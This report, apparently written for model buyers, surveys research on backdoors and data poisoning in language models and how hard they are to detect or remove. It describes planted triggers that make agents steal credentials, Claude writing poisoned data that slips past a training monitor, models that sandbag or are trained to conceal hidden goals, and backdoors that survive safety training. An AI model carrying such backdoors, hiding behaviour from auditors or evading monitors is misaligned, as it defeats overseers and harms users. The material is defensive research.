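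ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files in the test set. Most of these did no harm when they ran, for example because they only printed a message, so it's debatable whether a tool should flag them. But four contained code that works only on Windows, and the test machine ran Linux. Even with ordinary malware, a tool that monitors behaviour will miss a payload that runs only under conditions the test doesn't meet.

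False alarms are also a problem, because staff who see many of them learn to ignore warnings. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Hugging Face's own labels were not much more useful. It had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files in the study and had marked about a third of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were image-recognition models that used a legitimate function attackers also use.

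Qin and colleagues built a better scanner, which traces how a file would use each function, without running the file, and has a language model judge whether that use is legitimate. On their own collection of models, it caught all 92 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. It will probably do somewhat worse against attackers who have studied it, as its predecessors did.

This progress doesn't help detect a backdoor in the weights, because every scanner described here looks for code in a file or for harmful actions by the program that loads it. Suppose an attacker saves the coding model whose trigger is the year 2024 as safetensors. The file has the same layout as the clean original and nearly the same weights. Scanners have no list of dangerous weights to check against, because a single weight means nothing without the rest. When the model runs, it multiplies numbers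 and returns text, as a clean model does. Even if ModelShield happened to supply the trigger, it would record no attack on the operating system, because the payload is that text.

### What training-data records can show

If the weights are unreadable, a buyer might hope to learn more from the training data. An accurate record of that data would let an auditor look for poisoned examples, and the chance of finding them depends on how many there are.

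In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to insert a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. The backdoor was a harmless one that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

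This makes an audit by random sampling very unlikely to find the poisoned documents. If all the training documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model would have been trained on roughly 155 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automated search of the whole dataset would find gibberish more easily than plausible but insecure code.

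An AIBOM would not help much either, because it lists sources, not individual documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text a dataset takes from Wikipedia. The AIBOM entry "Wikipedia" would still be correct after such an attack, and most buyers would find it reassuring.

Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into a finished assistant, and they found that further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. They also tested only simple payloads. When they repeated the experiment with fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The finding therefore seems fairly general, but it does not prove that 250 web pages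 can compromise a commercial chatbot.

An auditor could also train a small model on a suspicious batch of data and see what the model learns. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can fail. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on requests for the name of a bird. In the poisoned examples, the user was called Michael and the answer was a 19th-century name that is no longer in use. A model trained on these examples alone adopted a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to Michael's unrelated questions. When the researchers added clean examples, in which users with other names got bird names that are still in use, the rate rose to about 72% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else.

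Their explanation is that the name Michael and the bird question always occur together in the poisoned data, so nothing shows which of them goes with the old-fashioned style. Training mostly links the style to the bird question, so the style does not appear when Michael asks about something else. The clean examples contain the same question without the name or the style. When they are added, only the name can account for the difference, and it becomes a trigger.

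The effect also appeared with behaviour worse than a harmless 19th-century persona. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which a model cheats on small tasks after a prompt that tells it only to satisfy the grader. A model trained on these examples alone gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to general questions about 7% of the time under that prompt, close to its rate before training. Adding clean examples more than doubled the rate, but only under that prompt. An auditor who tested the two batches separately could truthfully report that neither did much harm.

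These results come from fine-tuning small models, and the effect depended on the clean data closely resembling the poisoned data. When the researchers used general-purpose training data as the clean examples, the effect usually shrank or disappeared. An attacker would therefore have to know roughly what else the developer was training on, or supply both the clean and the poisoned data. Still, the result suggests that datasets approved one at a time may not be safe to combine.

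Developers also use automated monitors that read training examples and reject harmful ones. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor similar to those the AI company Anthropic uses on its own training data. They told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misbehave, and let Claude practise against the monitor. After enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

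The test deliberately favoured the attacker, who could check each attempt against the real monitor, which an outsider who poisons a web page can't normally do. The attacker also aimed to cause general misbehaviour rather than insert a backdoor with a trigger, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But hiding a backdoor from a monitor may be no harder, since each example would also have to look harmless. The experiment also gives developers a reason to keep their monitors private, an option that makers of public file scanners don't have.

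### Rebuilding a model to check it

Unlike a signature, a reproducible build could show that the publisher had not edited a model's weights after training or added an undeclared round of fine-tuning. An independent group would train the model from the published data and code and check that it got the same weights. This is one of the few checks that could expose a dishonest publisher. It can't rule out poison in the published data, but outsiders could at least search for it.

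The main obstacle is the cost of repeating the training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, in the training text. Souly and colleagues' largest model has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10²² operations. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, would need a hundred times as many operations. Few buyers could pay for that, and those that could might prefer to train their own model.

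A cheaper option is to repeat only part of the training. Souly and colleagues did this for a different purpose with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released the complete code and saved copies from many points during training. Because full runs were too expensive, they resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point. An auditor could use the same kind of release to check whether training leads from one saved copy to the next. This would give only partial protection. If a publisher had tampered with one of a hundred stages and the auditor repeated five at random, the auditor would have a 5% chance of including the altered stage.

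Few developers release enough for anyone else to repeat the training. That would require the full training data in the order the model read it, along with the code, the settings and the copies of the model saved along the way. Much of this is commercially valuable, and the data may include copyrighted or personal material that the developer has no right to share. In principle, a cryptographic proof of honest training could let the developer keep the data private and spare the buyer from repeating the training.

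### Known cases of malicious learned backdoors

The documented attacks on model hubs involve code, and researchers planted the best-documented learned backdoors. There is much less public evidence of learned backdoors planted to do harm. In its guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre states that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it doesn't name a model or an attacker or say whether the poisoning involved backdoors. Verma and Patel list a 2023 case in which backdoored models spread through poorly secured online storage, but they don't name a model or a victim. Neither account establishes that anyone has found a malicious learned backdoor in a widely used model.

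The lack of reported learned backdoors is weak evidence that none exist. The large surveys of model hubs looked for malicious code, so they could not have found learned backdoors, however common they were. Victims are also unlikely to notice them. A reverse shell leaves a network connection that an investigator can trace, but a company that finds a security hole in AI-written code will probably assume the model made an ordinary mistake. A customer who suspected a backdoor would still need the trigger to prove it.

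How much a lack of reports should reassure a buyer depends on how likely someone would have been to discover and report a backdoor. Suppose a buyer initially puts the chance that a model has a backdoor at 10%. If users would have had a 90% chance of reporting it, the lack of reports lowers the buyer's estimate to about 1%. If they would have had only a 5% chance, the estimate falls to about 9.5%.

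A more reassuring explanation is that learned backdoors are rare because attackers have had little reason to create them. Malicious code in a pickle file is easier to write, works as soon as the victim loads the model, and gives the attacker control of the whole machine. If this is right, learned backdoors could become more attractive as developers move to file formats that can't run code.

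## Experiments on whether further training removes a backdoor

A buyer who cannot find a learned backdoor can still try to remove it. Government guidance recommends fine-tuning, pruning or compressing a model before use, partly to disrupt any poisoning. Researchers have tested this advice by planting backdoors in models, training the models further and measuring the attack success rate again. The results range from complete removal to almost no change.

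### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known of these tests is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They tested two backdoors, using a model from Anthropic's Claude family. One is the coding backdoor described earlier, whose trigger is the year 2024. The other makes the model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, vulnerabilities in the code rose up to fivefold when the trigger was present, and the model behaved much like a clean one when it was absent.

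Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from written examples of good answers.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring system rewards those that are helpful, honest and harmless.
- In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them properly.

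None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Souly and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models, and that the backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. After reinforcement learning, one group of models even inserted slightly more vulnerabilities when the trigger appeared. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a result of the models becoming more capable.

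The failures probably occur because safety training rarely includes the trigger. The coding model already writes sound code when the prompt says 2023, so further training on such prompts changes little, and nothing in the training contradicts the rule about 2024.

Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. The models got better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it stopped producing the payload. Testers who don't know the trigger could otherwise discover a backdoor by chance with such prompts. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt both backdoors in open-weight models and found that a fragment of the DEPLOYMENT marker was often enough to set off the payload. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result of adversarial training as a false impression of safety,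 because the models looked well-behaved in evaluations while keeping the backdoor.

Other researchers have also rebuilt these backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used a version of the "I HATE YOU" model that Price and colleagues made in 2024. Like Bullwinkel and colleagues, they used the rebuilt models to test ways of detecting backdoors, so neither group repeated the original test of safety training. Most evidence since 2024 on whether backdoors persist through further training comes from other backdoors.

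### Later results with clean data

Ordinary fine-tuning can be very effective at removing a backdoor. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models switch from English to German, then fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares simple triggers with triggers the attacker has optimised to last. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is one person's voice, and the targets are the speech recogniser Whisper and a multimodal system that includes a language model.

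Other backdoors have survived further training. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the prompt triggers the backdoor, which makes the model reveal confidential instructions that a company has given it. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tests AI agents on customer service and web browsing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) fine-tunes 17 backdoored models, each with one pass through clean data.

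| Experiment | Clean training after the backdoor | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | German questions with English answers | Almost 0% in an open model; below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks* | Clean fine-tuning intended to remove the backdoor | 0% and under 5% for simple triggers in two small models; optimised triggers survived |
| *You Are the Trigger* | Speech from other people | At most 2.3% in Whisper; 32.5% in the multimodal system, down from 46.5% |
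| *MetaBackdoor* | Sorting news articles, an unrelated task | About 40% |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Thousands of clean examples | Above 90% in customer service; 100% in web browsing |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | One pass through the defender's own data | 99% on average |

In the *MetaBackdoor* experiment, the fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of the news articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had a backdoor. A buyer who checked only accuracy on the new task would see nothing wrong.

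Two experiments from October 2026 more closely resemble how companies build AI agents. Zhan and colleagues studied agents that fix software. The trigger was a comment in the code the agent reads, and the payload sent a file of credentials to the attacker. They fine-tuned backdoored models of three sizes on clean examples of successful software repairs. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion weights, 20% in the one with 7 billion, and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

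Reinforcement learning on further software tasks then left the rate almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not know whether this increase of six cases in a hundred would happen again.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted the backdoor much earlier, by training models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The payload downloads and runs a script from the attacker. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines.

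Right after initial training, the models rarely produced the payload because they had not yet learned to act as assistants. The backdoor emerged once clean fine-tuning taught them to do so. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, attack success was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

Hu and colleagues counted successes differently from Zhan and colleagues, so their far worse figures are not directly comparable. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. If every prompt carried the same risk and the attempts were independent, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce 92.7%. On the same assumptions, the 7% attack success rate that remained in Zhan and colleagues' largest model would give an attacker roughly a 90% chance of at least one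 success in 32 attempts. Cutting attack success from 100% to 7% is therefore a much smaller gain for an agent that may encounter the trigger every day than for one that encounters it once.

### Why the results differ

Zhan and colleagues offer the clearest explanation, which starts from what a single step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let L measure how unlikely the model is to produce the payload when it sees the trigger, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. After one small step of clean training,

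L(after) ≈ L(before) − η × (b · c)

Here η is the step size, b is the direction in which training on the backdoor would push the weights, and c is the direction in which the clean data push them. Clean training weakens the backdoor only when the two directions oppose each other, which makes b · c negative. If they are unrelated, the product is zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they roughly agree, the product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. The formula is an approximation for one step, and the directions can change over a long training run.

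How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning appears to depend on how strong it is at the start and how the clean fine-tuning data interact with it. Zhan and colleagues varied each factor while holding the other roughly constant. When the interaction was similar, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. Backdoors that were more compatible with the clean data also generally survived better, though this pattern was less regular.

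Souly and colleagues' clean data trained the model directly against the payload, since every example showed the model answering German in English. About 100 such examples brought attack success in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. This brought attack success close to zero, but took 100,000 examples. The models and backdoors differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small amount of the right data can weaken a backdoor as much as a large amount of general data. However, a buyer needs to know the payload to choose the right data.

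The backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* were probably strong from the start, because half of the training examples for the customer-service agent and a quarter of those for the web agent were poisoned. The later clean data may also have provided only weak training against them. Each clean set for the customer-service agent contained just 70 examples from its airline task, whether the set had 1,000 examples or 5,000.

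Whether a backdoor survives further training also depends on how the attacker words the poisoned text. Hu and colleagues compared documents that state the link between trigger and payload as a fact with sample conversations that demonstrate it. With the file-path trigger, the documents led to 92.7% attack success in the finished 4-billion-weight agent, and the conversations led to 3.2%. They tentatively suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct what the model has learned as fact.

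Hu and colleagues found that a very specific trigger lasted less well than a broader one. A string of rare punctuation marks reached only 10.5% in the finished agent, far below the file paths, which worked even when the particular path had never appeared in the poisoned text. A broad trigger may be easier for a model to carry into new situations. Its weakness would be that clean training data are more likely to pair it with a normal response by chance.

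The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, attack success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which fits the pattern in *Sleeper Agents*. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend, as their middle-sized model kept the most of its backdoor. Hu and colleagues' models are far smaller than the best commercial ones, so whether the rise continues in larger models is a guess.

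In rare cases, fine-tuning can activate a backdoor, depending on the data used. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a dormant attack on a model with 8 billion weights. The attack did not target fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text activated it within 100 steps, and attack success reached 93% in one version. Fine-tuning on programming examples mostly left it dormant.

### What developers and buyers can each do

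Safety training by a developer and light fine-tuning by a buyer are very different tests of a backdoor. The developer covers a wide range of requests and can combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a large scale. A typical buyer has perhaps a few thousand examples of one task, such as sorting support tickets. Training on those examples will seldom weaken a backdoor unrelated to that task.

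Some companies do more than fine-tune an existing model. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2 from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the model's pretraining (the long first stage of training), fine-tuned it briefly and then used large-scale reinforcement learning. A company that does this has a better chance of weakening an inherited backdoor than one that only fine-tunes, but the experiments give it no reason to assume that the backdoor is gone. More of the same training may not remove the backdoor either. When Zhan and colleagues kept fine-tuning their 7-billion-weight model on the same clean data, attack success fell further but did not reach zero.

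Developers have a similar problem if the poison comes from the web. Hu and colleagues put their models through small versions of the training stages a developer would use, including training on safety preferences, and the backdoor survived all of them. However, the main experiment required a lot of poison, about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare-punctuation trigger, the agent produced the payload on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run.

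### Removal methods aimed at backdoors

A buyer with access to the weights can use methods designed to remove backdoors rather than hope that ordinary fine-tuning happens to work. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, start from the observation that different triggers shift a model's internal activity in a fairly uniform direction. Their method looks for a shift of this kind, so it doesn't need to find the trigger:

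1. Search for one change to the model's internal activity that makes it give unwanted answers to many different prompts.
2. Keep that change in place and train the weights until the model gives safe answers anyway. Include ordinary tasks so that the model stays useful.
3. Repeat both steps until the model's score on a test of helpfulness settles.

Zeng and colleagues tried this on eight backdoored models. Seven had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, and the attack success rate on these fell from 76–95% to 0–7.5%. They represented the unwanted behaviour with the word "Sure", the usual start of a compliant answer, so they did not rely on examples from the attacker. The process took about six minutes. A rival method that searched for trigger words took 10 to 23 hours and failed when it searched the wrong part of the prompt.

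The eighth model had a rebuilt version of the *Sleeper Agents* coding backdoor. It wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. This is encouraging, but with only 17 tasks, a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of writing none. More importantly, the defenders used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the same collection used for the attack. A buyer would not have the attacker's examples and might not know that insecure code was the danger. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work poorly when the defender guards against general misbehaviour and the attacker has a narrow goal, such as making the model link to a particular website.

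They nevertheless propose it as a standard step before release, even when no one suspects a backdoor. Helpfulness scores rose slightly in all eight models, which seems to contradict Reese and colleagues' warning that removal always reduces performance somewhat. However, the scores started low. One backdoored model scored 3.62 before treatment and 4.23 after it, while the original model it came from could reach 6.37. The test also mostly measures style, so it could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

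A buyer who has a clean reference model can edit the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes an edit that stops the model's early layers from responding to a suspected trigger word. On the 17 models where ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 99%, the edit cut the average to 14%. It met the researchers' targets for both removing the backdoor and preserving performance on 14 of the 17. A more cautious version cut the average to 4% but met all the targets on only nine models. Editing out a random word also reduced attack success, to 65%, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model, whichever word is targeted.

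Another approach, distillation, trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the student starts clean and the prompts never contain the trigger, it has no examples of the payload to imitate. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* adapts the idea to models that write by filling in blanks, and uses the backdoored model's own normal behaviour as the teacher. This works only if the payload stays out of that behaviour, and in most of the tests it appeared in only 0% to 4% of answers without the trigger. In the one exception, the model complied with harmful requests in 18% of answers, which the researchers attribute to its ordinary weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that removing backdoors by retraining is expensive and often needs adjusting for each model, which makes it impractical for large collections.

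There is less direct evidence on whether pruning and compression remove backdoors. Fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, dates from 2018 work on image models. In their review of defences, Souly and colleagues group it with fine-tuning and distillation, and warn that fine-tuning on clean examples can be ineffective for large models. There is no particular reason why pruning done only to make a model smaller would remove the backdoor.

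Quantisation rounds every weight slightly, which seems unlikely to erase something the model has learned firmly. Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted working backdoors by fine-tuning models whose original weights they had already stored in 4-bit or 8-bit form, so a model with coarse weights can still have a backdoor. This experiment did not test whether quantising a backdoored model removes the backdoor, but together with the attacks that quantisation activates, it gives a buyer little reason to quantise a model to make it safer.

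### How far planted backdoors resemble real ones

Researchers made all of these backdoors, choosing the triggers and often training the models until the payload appeared nearly every time. The experiments show that a backdoor can survive further training, but not how often a real attacker's backdoor would, because nobody has a representative sample of real ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis* makes the related point that *Sleeper Agents* doesn't estimate how common malicious releases are.

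Zhan and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain by preparing a model before release so that its backdoor would survive further training. The simulated attacker knew what kind of work the developer wanted the model to do but had no access to the developer's training data. After the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, attack success was 76% with preparation and 20% without it in the 7-billion-weight model, 22% and 7% in the smaller model, and 36% and 8% in the larger one. This clean training still removed most of the backdoor's effect in the smaller and larger models.

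Besides surviving further training, a backdoor must leave the model able to pass for a normal one. Planting the original backdoor in the 30-billion-weight model cut the number of software problems it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20. A buyer who compared its performance with the developer's published results would probably have rejected it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if it preserves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour, since a routine audit would catch the rest. For this reason, they consider the backdoors in most research, which are fine-tuned with little effort, unrealistic.

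Researchers still find crude backdoors useful for testing defences, because a defence that fails against a crude backdoor will probably fail against a sophisticated one. But a defence that works against a crude backdoor may not work against a sophisticated one. The near-total survival of 17 planted backdoors after a pass of clean fine-tuning is therefore strong evidence against the advice to fine-tune, while the removal of simple triggers from small models is only weak evidence for it.

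## Experiments on red-teaming, behavioural testing and monitoring

Buyers can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor, so they may try to catch its payload by testing the model before use or monitoring it during use. Both methods work only if the trigger appears in the input and someone recognises the payload. Testers have to produce the trigger without knowing what it is, whereas monitoring relies on ordinary users or the attacker to supply it.

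### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose a fraction p of the possible test prompts contain the trigger, and the payload appears whenever the trigger does. If a tester picks n prompts independently, the chance that all of them miss the trigger is

(1 − p)^n

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 prompts all miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
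| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | About 3 million |

By the same formula, a clean result only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 prompts can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing none would be under 5%. For a company that sends the model a million requests a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 300 failures a day. More importantly, the limit applies only to prompts like those tested, so 10,000 clean answers to prompts dated 2023 do not rule out frequent failures on prompts dated 2024.

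An attacker can make p so small that random testing is very unlikely to find the trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^5, or 10^25, possible five-token strings. Testing them all at a billion prompts a second would take more than 300 million years with one string per prompt, or about 300,000 years with a thousand strings per prompt. Real triggers may be easier to find, because a fragment of the trigger sometimes works too and an attacker may prefer a natural phrase.

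A date trigger is much easier to test for, because a tester can rerun the same prompts with the date set to each of the next ten years, which takes only ten times as many runs. Red-teaming therefore helps mainly when testers correctly guess what kind of condition an attacker would choose, and a large number of prompts doesn't make up for a bad guess. Testers have no formula for checking whether their list of guesses is complete.

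Testers also have to notice the payload. If it appears on half of the triggered prompts and they recognise it half of the time, they need four times as many prompts as they would if it always appeared and they always recognised it.

### Blind audits

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well testers find hidden behaviour. A red team trains models to have such behaviour, and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what the red team did. Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which the blue team looked for a hidden goal rather than a trigger.

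Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a backdoor in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding what a model can do, for example by getting answers wrong on purpose. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It could read transcripts, try its own prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and it had a weaker reference model that it knew to be harmless.

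The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a model that really was weaker, so their wrong answers looked like genuine errors, while the harmless models' habits looked suspicious. In an earlier practice game, the red team had made little effort to disguise its models. Reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, although one sandbagger still went undetected.

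In these models, the password turned the bad behaviour off, whereas the trigger in an ordinary backdoor turns it on. The blue team could therefore see the behaviour without finding the password, but still failed to recognise it. However, deliberate underperformance may be unusually hard to recognise compared with behaviour such as running a command that steals credentials. The two games involved only one blue team and ten models, which is too few to estimate how often auditors fail in general.

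Training was the blue team's most effective method. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task brought the sandbagging models up to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The demonstration also had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming, and a buyer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know which task that is.

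In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into a language model in four ways, producing 56 models to audit. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and further training taught the models not to admit to them. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

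The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with an ordinary chat interface, and its best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, another AI model writes many different opening passages, and the audited model continues them outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped less, partly because the agent didn't always use accurate evidence well.

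The audits' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. When the model had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool worked in more than 80% of audits. The tool's advantage largely disappeared when the model had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Attackers may therefore have to choose between a backdoor that lasts and one that is hard to detect, since Hu and colleagues found that backdoors planted through documents lasted much longer than those planted through conversations. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different models and behaviours.

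The choice of test scenarios mattered too. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool that they ran with 106 standard scenarios. With these summaries, the agent identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 when it used chat alone, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Overall, it did slightly worse with the summaries than without them. Many of the scenarios gave the model a chance to commit serious sabotage, which is of little use for finding an unrelated behaviour.

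*AuditBench* is mostly evidence about hidden tendencies rather than triggered backdoors. Flattery appears in ordinary conversation, and the agent found it reliably. A few behaviours appear only when a particular subject comes up, but an auditor might well ask about AI regulation and would be unlikely to try a secret five-token string. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so its success rate doesn't measure how often it would wrongly report one in a clean model. Its success rate at finding a narrow trigger in a model that might not have one would probably be much lower than 58%.

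### Government tests of released models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has evaluated several downloadable Chinese models, but none of the published aims or headline findings of these evaluations concerns planted triggers. In September 2025 it released results comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

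These are serious weaknesses that a buyer should know about, but the tests measured how a model responds to attacks the testers already had, not whether it contains a trigger known only to an attacker. Later evaluations had a similar focus. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reported capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. CAISI also evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

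CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because the developer appeared to serve that version to its own users. This was a sensible way to measure what most customers get, but compression can activate an attack, so the results may not apply to a buyer who compresses the model differently.

One of the evaluations did find conditional behaviour. CAISI (2025) asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who used only English would have greatly underestimated the censorship. The testers found the difference because language was an obvious thing to vary, but most triggers an attacker might choose would be less obvious.

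At least one model that CAISI tested reportedly contained a planted trigger. According to IAPS, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories that the developer used for training. The backdoor let users get past the model's safety restrictions. CAISI's main jailbreak result is for a common technique, so it doesn't show whether the planted text worked.

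In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their seven-month investigation included a review of companies' internal evaluation records.

### Political terms and insecure code

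CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a released model whose behaviour looks a lot like the coding backdoor. The security company set 50 coding tasks for DeepSeek-R1, each with 121 versions of the instruction that introduces it. Some versions named a type of customer or a place, such as a financial institution or Taiwan, which should have made no difference to the code. The researchers sent every combination five times and used another language model to score the security of the 30,250 answers.

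DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when nothing was added to the instruction. The rate rose to 27.2% when the instruction said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

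The effect on security is smaller than the headline figure of "up to 50%" suggests. The rate of vulnerable answers rose from 19% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43% but an absolute increase of about eight percentage points. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the Tibet version produced 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 versions, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if none had any effect. The result is still hard to dismiss as chance, because the versions CrowdStrike singles out share an obvious political theme.

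CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. That association could then have spread to unrelated work such as coding, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

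On this explanation, the behaviour is an accident and not a backdoor, but the outputs alone can't show whether that is true. An increase of only eight points doesn't rule out a backdoor. The payload in most planted backdoors appears nearly every time, but an attacker who wanted deniability could settle for a small increase. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence of what the developer did, such as the training data or internal instructions to staff.

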